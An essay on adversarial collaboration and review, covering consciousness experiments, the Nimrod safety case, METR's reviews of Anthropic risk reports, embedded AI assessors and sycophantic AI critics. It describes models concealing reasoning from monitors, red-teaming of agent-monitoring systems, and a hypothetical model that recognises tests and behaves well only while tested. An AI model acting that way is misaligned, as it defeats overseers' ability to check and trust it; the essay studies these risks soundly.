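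Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted and which results would count against it. Researchers committed to neither theory then recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while a picture was visible, but the consortium did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared, but the burst at disappearance was mostly missing. Both theories also made some correct predictions. Activity at the back lasted about as long as the picture did, and activity at the front carried information about what kind of picture it was.

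Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory said the electrodes may have sampled too little of the relevant area to detect the synchrony. Supporters of workspace theory questioned whether the viewers had paid enough attention to a picture's disappearance for the test to be fair. Either objection could be correct, but both sides had accepted the design.

The argument outside the project became more bitter. In September 2023, after the consortium presented its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected partly to news coverage that treated the theory as a leading one that had passed a serious test.

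The experiment was still informative, especially for people who supported neither theory. Suppose an onlooker gives each theory a 30% probability and the possibility that both are wrong 40%. If each theory's failed prediction makes the results half as likely under that theory as they would be if both were wrong, the onlooker should now give each theory about 21% and the possibility that both are wrong 57%. A supporter of either theory could truthfully say that the other had not become more likely relative to their own, but supporters of both should be less confident than before.

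### One result, two readings

Political psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals. Some say they do, some say both sides are about equally rigid, and some say people at the political extremes are the most rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in favour of each view.

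They began by listing 44 ways of measuring rigidity. Each researcher rated every measure separately, and the team discarded any that even one of them thought flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence. The team then tested 26 pairs of political claims on 2,012 people to find pairs that were fair to both sides. In one such pair, the first claim was that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. The team left all the statistics to an analyst who had not published in favour of any of the three views and had no part in the design.

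In the main studies, 6,181 Americans rated how accurate such claims were from 0 to 100, read a short report of research supporting each claim, and rated the claims again.

| | Average rise among liberals | Average rise among conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 20.4 points | 17.7 points |
| Second study | 14.7 points | 12.8 points |

The gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation in each study. The paper's overall figure is half that, probably because conservatives made up a larger share of the first study, in which everyone moved further. People with extreme views also moved slightly less than moderates. Between 11% and 25% of participants, depending on the claim and the study, rated a claim as less accurate after reading evidence for it. Without a comparison group, those figures are not good evidence of backfire.

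The team agreed on the size and direction of all these effects but not on what they meant. Those who believe conservatives are more rigid can point out that the difference appeared in both studies, on materials chosen to be fair, and never ran the other way, while those who believe in symmetry can point out that it is almost zero. The researchers had deliberately not set a minimum difference that would matter, because they thought any such threshold arbitrary and wanted to interpret the results together. This left each of them free to keep their old view. If they had agreed beforehand to count a gap of under three points as no gap, the results would have supported symmetry, whereas a one-point threshold would have supported the view that conservatives are more rigid.

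Bowes and colleagues conclude that researchers, themselves included, may need to revise their beliefs and should study when rigidity appears instead of who has more of it. The paper doesn't report its authors' credences before and after the project, so readers can't tell how much any of them changed their minds. The team discarded 43 measures and kept one that everyone accepted, but it expects other measures to give different results, so researchers can continue the dispute using one of those.

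*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) did record how the opponents' confidence changed. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a crowd of pictures. Two camps disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewers live. Language models sorted the camps' published claims, picked out the main disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers then improved. Two experiments found a larger overestimate in that case, and the camps' confidence in the key hypotheses moved closer together. The study did not compare the AI-assisted version with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the software may have contributed nothing to the agreement.

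Opponents who converge after a joint experiment have responded to its result, but they may be no closer to the truth, because they can build a shared mistaken assumption into the experiment. The consciousness project, by contrast, produced better evidence, but the theories' defenders showed hardly any change of mind. The evidence may be enough for a research community deciding which theory to fund or teach. But the leading figures in a dispute usually train the community's students and review its papers, so it still matters whether they respond.

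### The Nimrod safety case

All these projects depended on an experiment whose result could count against a participant's view. Engineers often have to judge a system before such an experiment is possible, because they can't, for example, crash aircraft just to measure the crash rate. In several industries, they write a *safety case*, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI companies have begun to write similar documents about their models.

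On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer the government asked to investigate, reported in 2009 that escaped fuel had most likely touched a hot pipe. This danger had been in the design for decades, and the safety case that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared between 2001 and 2005 should have revealed it.

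Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, and so had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left unresolved about 40% of the hazards it had listed, but gave the Ministry of Defence the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ, which was supposed to check the work independently, supported its acceptance without properly reading the reports.

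Thirty years of flying was evidence that the aircraft was safe, but everyone had taken it into account before work on the safety case began. The safety case could have justified more confidence only if those preparing it had looked for faults that those years might not have exposed. Instead, they counted the same record again and produced a thick file that seemed to be independent support.

### Searching for defeaters

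Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that safety cases in general are prone to confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful evidence favourably. Leveson would instead have engineers show how the system could cause harm, as they do in traditional hazard analysis.

Defenders of safety cases reply that one can build this task into the argument by making reviewers search for *defeaters*, reasons that the argument might fail. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a method in which confidence may rise only as people find defeaters and rule them out. Suppose a company says that a model can't do some dangerous task because it failed every test. One kind of defeater undermines the evidence, such as a bug in the tests. Another leaves the test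 results in place but undermines the inference from them, such as the possibility that the model might succeed with better tools. A third contradicts the conclusion directly, such as a report that someone saw the model do the task.

This answers Leveson only if the people searching want to find defeaters. A company could list ten defeaters, rule out nine and report that score without ever having thought of an eleventh. "The Best Case Against Us" has the same weakness in a less formal layout. The bias can also work in the other direction, because someone whose job is to show that a system is dangerous will read doubtful evidence as a sign of danger. A written case that AI will end in catastrophe therefore needs a search for defeaters as much as a safety case does, preferably by people who think the case is wrong.

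Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. Anthropic made a similar choice for its first full document of this kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they call it a risk report because it describes the existing level of risk rather than arguing that the risk falls below a preset limit. This avoids the assumption that ruined the Nimrod safety case, but it also means the report doesn't state what level of risk would have counted as failure.

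### What METR accepted, disputed and got changed

The report concerned *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It had its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR review the argument. METR, the outside evaluator whose findings may settle one of the 2023 collaboration's cruxes, saw an unredacted version, sent the company written questions and interviewed staff.

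METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades 16 of the report's claims. METR agreed with 14 of them, including the overall conclusion, and mostly agreed with the other two. It also thought Anthropic had good reasons for what it left out of the public version.

The main dispute was over how well Opus 4 could conceal its reasoning. METR thought Anthropic had been unclear about which kinds of task its claim covered and was probably too confident about what its monitoring would catch. These concerns slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion but did not overturn it. On a smaller point, Anthropic had cited how easily people can trick the model into misbehaving as a sign that it was too unreliable to carry out a complicated plan. METR considered this barely any evidence, because a capable system can also be easy to trick. METR also asked Anthropic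 to say which pieces of evidence would have changed the conclusion if they had come out differently.

An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of those 12 are new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. At METR's request, Anthropic also disclosed more about how the models compared with earlier ones. Bowman and colleagues say the drafting and the two reviews led them to substantially revise their account of the threats, and supported training changes intended to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor. They don't separate METR's influence from the internal team's. They also disagree with some of the criticisms and think more time would have resolved part of the disagreement.

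METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports, two of them on whether AI could automate research and development dangerously fast.

| Anthropic's report | METR on the risk | METR's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025, sabotage | Low | Too confident about concealed reasoning |
| February 2026, automated research | Very low | The report's evidence did not establish this |
| August 2026, automated research | Low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

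The second review was the harshest. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and agreed only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. The third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepted that the models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but disagreed with Anthropic about an alarm the company had set for itself.

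METR agreed each time that the risk was low, which could mean that the risk was low or that METR is an easy reviewer. But METR has often found faults elsewhere, which makes its agreement stronger evidence that the risk was low. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also revealed some.

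METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the problems that worry people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Its staff have no obvious reason to want reassuring results, so their agreement that a model is safe is stronger evidence than the same verdict from an AI enthusiast. For the same reason, their objections are slightly weaker evidence than an enthusiast's would be. Few groups that publish warnings about AI ask optimists to review their work on comparable terms.

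Companies rarely show what a review changed. For two of these reports, METR made this easier to see by reviewing both the original and a revised version. METR (2026) did so for a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published both reviews with an account of how they differ. Readers can see which criticisms led to revisions without relying on the company's or METR's memory.

### Who chooses the assessors, and who can cut their reports

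On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic chose METR and provided equipment and office space for the six people involved. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove confidential information.

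The first results showed why that last power matters. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in earlier years. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

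Like Mill's laity, readers of that assessment can accept its conclusions on trust but can't check the reasoning behind them. Neither can a critic who suspects that METR has misread the data. Readers do at least know from the disclosure how much they are taking on trust.

A month later OpenAI announced its own programme, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that they can publish independently but that the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in September that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A short delay is normal when a finding would help attackers, but it also lets a company announce the problem and the repair together.

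The terms of outside review vary between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people spent four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of the conditions. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

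Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most explicit about limits. During the six-week pilot, OpenAI approves individual staff members and decides on each request for further access. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

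OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors' scope is too narrow. She says only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks conversations with staff matter because "They tell you what you're missing." OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

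Dependence on access seems to be a bigger problem than money. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and facilities, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took none from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. But Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful even without pay. In Kahneman's procedure, both sides had to accept the arbiter, and the arbiter kept the data. Here, the company under review picks the assessor and decides what the assessor may see, and the company's critics have no say in either decision.

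### Peer review of alignment research

Most alignment research never goes through an arrangement like these. Researchers post it online or submit it to a machine learning conference, where a few anonymous reviewers decide whether to accept it. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest such conferences, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Acceptance or rejection is therefore fairly weak evidence of whether a paper's argument is sound.

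Newer venues concentrate on safety, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference, which was first held in Paris in February 2025 and invited researchers to submit papers. A specialised venue can find reviewers who know the subject, but they are more likely to share the author's assumptions, like the specialists who kept defending vitamin E. The forum LessWrong asks its members each year to reassess posts that are at least a year old. By then events may have shown whether an argument was sound, but most voters belong to the community whose arguments they are judging.

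There is little evidence that any of this has changed the conclusions of alignment research, since a list of accepted papers doesn't show whether a reviewer made anyone weaken or withdraw a claim. Some evidence could be collected from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, which publishes its reviews, the authors' replies and the revised papers. A researcher could take a few hundred alignment submissions, count how often the main claim became weaker between the first and last versions, and check whether alarming claims were weakened as often as reassuring ones.

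## A procedure for adversarial review in alignment research

Alignment researchers often admit weaknesses in their own work, but outsiders seldom get to look for them. For *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) read ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their own limitations. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person coded all ten papers, so the figures are only indicative. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases for AI alignment and notes that none of it had gone through formal peer review.

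Navaie proposes eight principles for the field, one of which is that review should routinely include attempts to break safety claims. The procedure below is narrower. It covers one claim at a time and records whether criticism changed anyone's beliefs. It is the same for claims that an AI system is safe and claims that it is dangerous.

### The seven steps

1. The author states one claim precisely, and the author and the critic each write down a credence and how certain they feel. This stops the claim from shifting during the argument and shows whether anyone merely became surer. The capital punishment studies give good reason to compare answers from before and after instead of asking people how far they have moved. Nobody has shown that writing down a credence makes people more accurate.
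2. People who reject the claim choose the critic. Authors who choose for themselves tend to pick objections they can answer. Probability theory gives this step strong support, and the experiments on sincere dissent give it weaker support.
3. People who hold the opposing view approve the author's summary of it, so that the author doesn't refute something nobody believes. The support is a handful of cases, such as the joint statement on "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", but the step costs little.
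4. Both parties list the results that would count against the claim and the credence they would have after each. Otherwise they can read almost any result as support. This step has the best experimental backing. Imagining the opposite result removed most of the bias in how students judged studies, and psychologists predicted fairly well how replications would change their minds.
5. They run the test or, if that is impossible, record a forecast with a date. This stops the better debater from winning by default. Eight weeks of argument about AI risk persuaded few people, while the consciousness experiment gave onlookers real evidence against two theories. Even so, the theories' supporters hardly moved.
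6. They publish everyone's credences from before and after, along with every objection that still has no answer. Readers may otherwise assume that a good reply exists for everything. The support is indirect: people in one study became less certain about a bicycle when they noticed that its description left something out.
7. They return on a date fixed at the start and record what has happened since. The vitamin E and ego-depletion papers are strong evidence of the problem, since later authors kept citing both claims as if nobody had contradicted them. No study shows that a fixed date would help.

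### An example with numbers

Suppose a company trains a model to follow a written set of principles. One of the company's researchers claims, with 80% credence, that the model will follow them in situations unlike any in its training. People who doubt the company's methods choose a critic, whose credence in the claim is 30%. The critic thinks the model has learned to behave well in familiar situations without learning the principles behind the behaviour. The researcher summarises this view in two paragraphs, which the critic and two like-minded colleagues approve after correcting one sentence.

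The claim is still too vague to test, so the researcher and the critic agree that it covers every situation that arises in the model's first two years of use. The critic then writes 200 unusual scenarios and keeps them from the company. Three judges who don't know what either side predicted decide whether each response follows the principles, and the model passes if at least 190 responses do. The researcher and the critic agree that the model will pass with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. A pass therefore triples the odds that the claim is true, and a failure divides them by seven.

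| | Before | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 80% | 92% | 36% |
| Critic | 30% | 56% | 6% |

Either result shrinks the 50-point gap between the researcher and the critic by more than a quarter. But the researcher's odds stay about nine times the critic's, because both multiply their odds by the same number. Still, repeating the same result would move both towards the same end of the scale. After three independent passes, the researcher would be at 99% and the critic at 92%.

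The agreed figures also make it easy to see when a researcher updates too little. If the model fails and the researcher reports a credence of 65%, they have moved towards the critic, but only about a third as far as they had promised. They should then say what else they learned, or admit that they trusted the test less than they had said.

A more suspicious critic might think that a model without the principles would recognise the test and behave well until it was over. Suppose this critic gives a pass a 90% chance whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the critic stays at 30% after either result. A pass takes the researcher to 92% and widens the gap between them to 62 points. A failure takes the researcher to 36%, close to the critic, but the critic can't count it as evidence against the claim, having given it the same 10% chance either way. For failures to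 count, the critic has to say that they are more likely if the claim is false. For example, a critic who gives a pass a 90% chance if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false would go to 33% after a pass and 18% after a failure.

It is much better to discover this before running the test. The disagreement turns out to be about whether the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, so the two could study that first. They could also replace the scenarios with records of real use, where nothing indicated a test.

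### Costs and objections

Qualified critics are scarce. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to AAAI, a large AI conference, roughly doubled in a year to more than 30,000. The organisers of a planned journal for alignment research argue in *An Alignment Journal* that too few people review because they gain so little from it. According to *An alignment journal features and policies*, the organisers intend to recruit from the whole research community, name the reviewers of accepted papers, and let reviewers sign an abstract of their own. This should attract more reviewers, though not necessarily ones who disagree with the author. The full procedure probably makes sense only for claims that a large decision depends on, such as whether to release a model.

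A critic paid by the reviewed party has a reason to be gentle, as do outside assessors who depend on a company for access. A third party could instead pay the critic a flat fee, agreed before anyone knows the result. Navaie suggests bounties for people who find flaws, but a bounty rewards critics for exaggerating small flaws.

Some goals are too vague to test. No experiment can show that a model "shares human values" until someone specifies how a model that didn't share them would behave. But once the claim is made precise, the author may test a narrow version and then claim the broad one. The researcher in the example should therefore publish two credences, one that the model will pass on a fresh set of 200 scenarios and one that it will keep to its principles generally.

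There may be no early evidence for or against claims about the distant future. To look for some, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which plausible events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The answers were turned into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much they would learn from them. The questions due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites, but the best of them still scored under 4% of the maximum. It asked whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. The method also took a lot of work. If two parties can't find any early event that would change either one's view, they should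 publish their credences and say that they found no such event, and neither should cite what happens in the next few years as support.

Review can also become a ritual, as the Nimrod safety case did. Navaie expects this of any system of rules and proposes spot checks, public corrections and a lottery that picks some claims for independent verification. A community can also track how often its authors' claims fail their tests. The researcher in the example should give the model a 22% chance of failing. If twenty authors with the same credence ran equally good tests on separate claims, the chance that every claim would pass would be below 1%. A long run of passes would suggest that the tests are too easy or that the authors are far too unsure of their claims.

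### Fantl on closed-mindedness

In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl (2024) calls people open-minded towards an argument if they would lower their confidence in their own view after finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. He thinks people sometimes shouldn't be open-minded towards counterarguments, for three reasons.

1. People can know that a controversial claim is true even while facing an argument against it that they can't fault.
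2. People who know something should do whatever that fact gives them a decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it.

People who know that a claim is false also know that any argument for it is misleading, and they should disregard such arguments. This is Kripke's puzzle again, except that Fantl accepts the conclusion that Harman tried to avoid. Fantl applies it to contested subjects such as vaccines and the Kennedy assassination.

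Fantl admits that the principle doesn't help people determine whether they know something, and that people who wrongly think they know will misuse it. He compares it to the rule that a dish without peanuts is safe for someone with a peanut allergy. The rule is true, but a cook who is wrong about what is in the dish could still harm someone by following it. The principle is therefore of little use in the AI debate. A researcher who gives a claim an 80% probability is not claiming to know it. If LeCun and Yampolskiy each claimed to know what will happen, each could use the principle to ignore the other, and at least one of them would be wrong.

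In *Let Me Think About It More*, Ballantyne (2024) questions Fantl's view that amateurs can dismiss counterarguments more easily than experts. Fantl replies that an argument will naturally look worrying to an amateur who doesn't understand it, and that the amateur may presume an expert could find the mistake. He concedes that amateurs may lose their knowledge if they learn that an expert tried and failed to find it. A newcomer who hears that "someone has answered that" should therefore find out whether a critic accepted the answer.

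Fantl also argues that people who debate an argument they have already decided to reject must either hide this, which is deceptive, or admit it, which puts the other person off. Communities that publish critiques of themselves face the same problem. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, thinks such conversations can still do good without objectionable deception. The fourth step of the procedure helps by requiring authors who would not change their view after any listed result to say so before the critic spends weeks on the review. A community can't review every objection and may reasonably decline some, as long as it doesn't count those as answered.

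### AI models as critics

AI models could ease the shortage of critics. For its 2026 conference, AAAI provided an AI-written review for each of the 22,977 papers in full review. This took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. Biswas and colleagues report that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews made too much of minor issues. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

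In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Newer models are probably better. But different AI models raised the same point far more often than different people did (21% versus 3%). Three AI reviewers finding no problems is therefore weaker evidence than three equally skilled people finding none, just as a second outsider adds little if they trained with the first.

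AI critics can also share a bias. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, found that AI reviewers favoured AI-written papers and kept giving low scores to human-written papers about limitations such as risk and fairness, although human judges thought those papers valuable. If this extends to alignment research, AI critics will be too hard on papers that warn of danger. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) studied AI critics inside automated searches for better machine learning models. It found that the searches withstood random errors from a critic but not errors that were all in the same direction. It recommends comparing results with and without a critic before relying on it.

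A more familiar worry is that models tend to agree with whoever is using them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, people saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess.

| Where the later sequences came from | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
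|---|---|---|
| A chatbot with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| A random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

Batista and Griffiths attribute the difference to how the chatbot chooses its examples. If someone guesses "numbers that go up by two", it tends to offer an example like 8, 10, 12. The chatbot picks the example to fit the guess, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who thinks the example came from the true rule will become surer with every round, even if they reason perfectly. "The Best Case Against Us" could have the same problem if its objections came from a chatbot that was told the paper's view and asked for the best case against it.

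*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on everyday choices such as naming a cat or taking a job. Many newer models were less likely to favor Luna when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when asked a neutral question. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. These choices have no correct answer, so the test doesn't show that a model would abandon a sound technical objection.

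AI reviewers may also give in when authors reply. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) compared AI reviewers' verdicts with a conference's real decisions. The study gave three kinds of AI reviewer a rebuttal that another AI had written on the authors' behalf. Their agreement with the conference fell by about 5 to 10 points out of 100 after they read it. One possible cause is that they were too willing to agree with the rebuttal.

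Authors who choose their own AI critic may well prefer an agreeable one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable model became surer that they were in the right and trusted that model more. It would be safer for people who disagree with the paper to write the model's instructions, without saying who wrote the paper or what answer anyone wants. They could also ask the model to attack the opposite claim. If it sounds equally confident both times, its confidence is weak evidence for or against either claim. A person who holds the opposing view should decide whether a reply answers an objection.

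An AI model told to attack a paper is closer to a devil's advocate than to an authentic dissenter, because it would attack a paper arguing the opposite just as readily, and its readers know this. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) suggests that AI could play this role better than a person, because people struggle to argue for things they don't believe. But in Nemeth's experiments the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used the same words, so better arguments would not have removed the difference in their effects.

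The label may matter less when readers can check the criticism. GPT-4 Turbo lowered belief in conspiracy theories mainly by giving people facts, and readers can confirm a bug in someone's code regardless of who found it. The label may matter more for a judgement such as whether a scenario is realistic. An AI critic can also help people who already disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group with an AI devil's advocate said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." All this suggests giving the AI to the human critic, who can use it to search for errors and then sign the objections they believe.

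### How to test the procedure

No one has tried all seven steps together, so the procedure needs a trial. Organisers could select alignment papers whose main claims will be tested within three years and assign them at random to ordinary or adversarial review. Authors in both groups would state a credence and their certainty before and after review. Three years later, people who don't know which review each paper received would search all the papers equally hard for errors. Otherwise, adversarial review might seem to produce worse papers because it drew more attention to their faults.

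The organisers would count the serious corrections each paper needed after publication. They would also measure the authors' calibration, meaning whether about 80% of the claims they gave 80% credence turned out to be true. They could score each credence by squaring its difference from the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An 80% credence scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Credences are useful because measuring only corrections would require a large trial. If adversarial review cut the share of papers needing serious correction from 20% to 10%, the organisers would need about 200 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

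Large conferences have been willing to run such experiments. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one at ICML, which randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on AI or to a policy that allowed limited use. The two policies led to almost identical acceptance rates, 27.0% and 26.5%. But 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a later survey admitted to using AI anyway, which would tend to hide any difference. A trial of adversarial review should therefore record what critics and authors actually did. The paper also mentions an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught an error that researchers had planted. Planting errors in a trial of adversarial review would give the organisers a first result within months.

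The organisers could add a third group that uses AI critics. They could also send every author a new objection from a real opponent a few months after review. They should say beforehand what results would count against the procedure. For example, they might agree to abandon it if authors in the adversarial group became more certain than the others without being better calibrated or needing fewer corrections.
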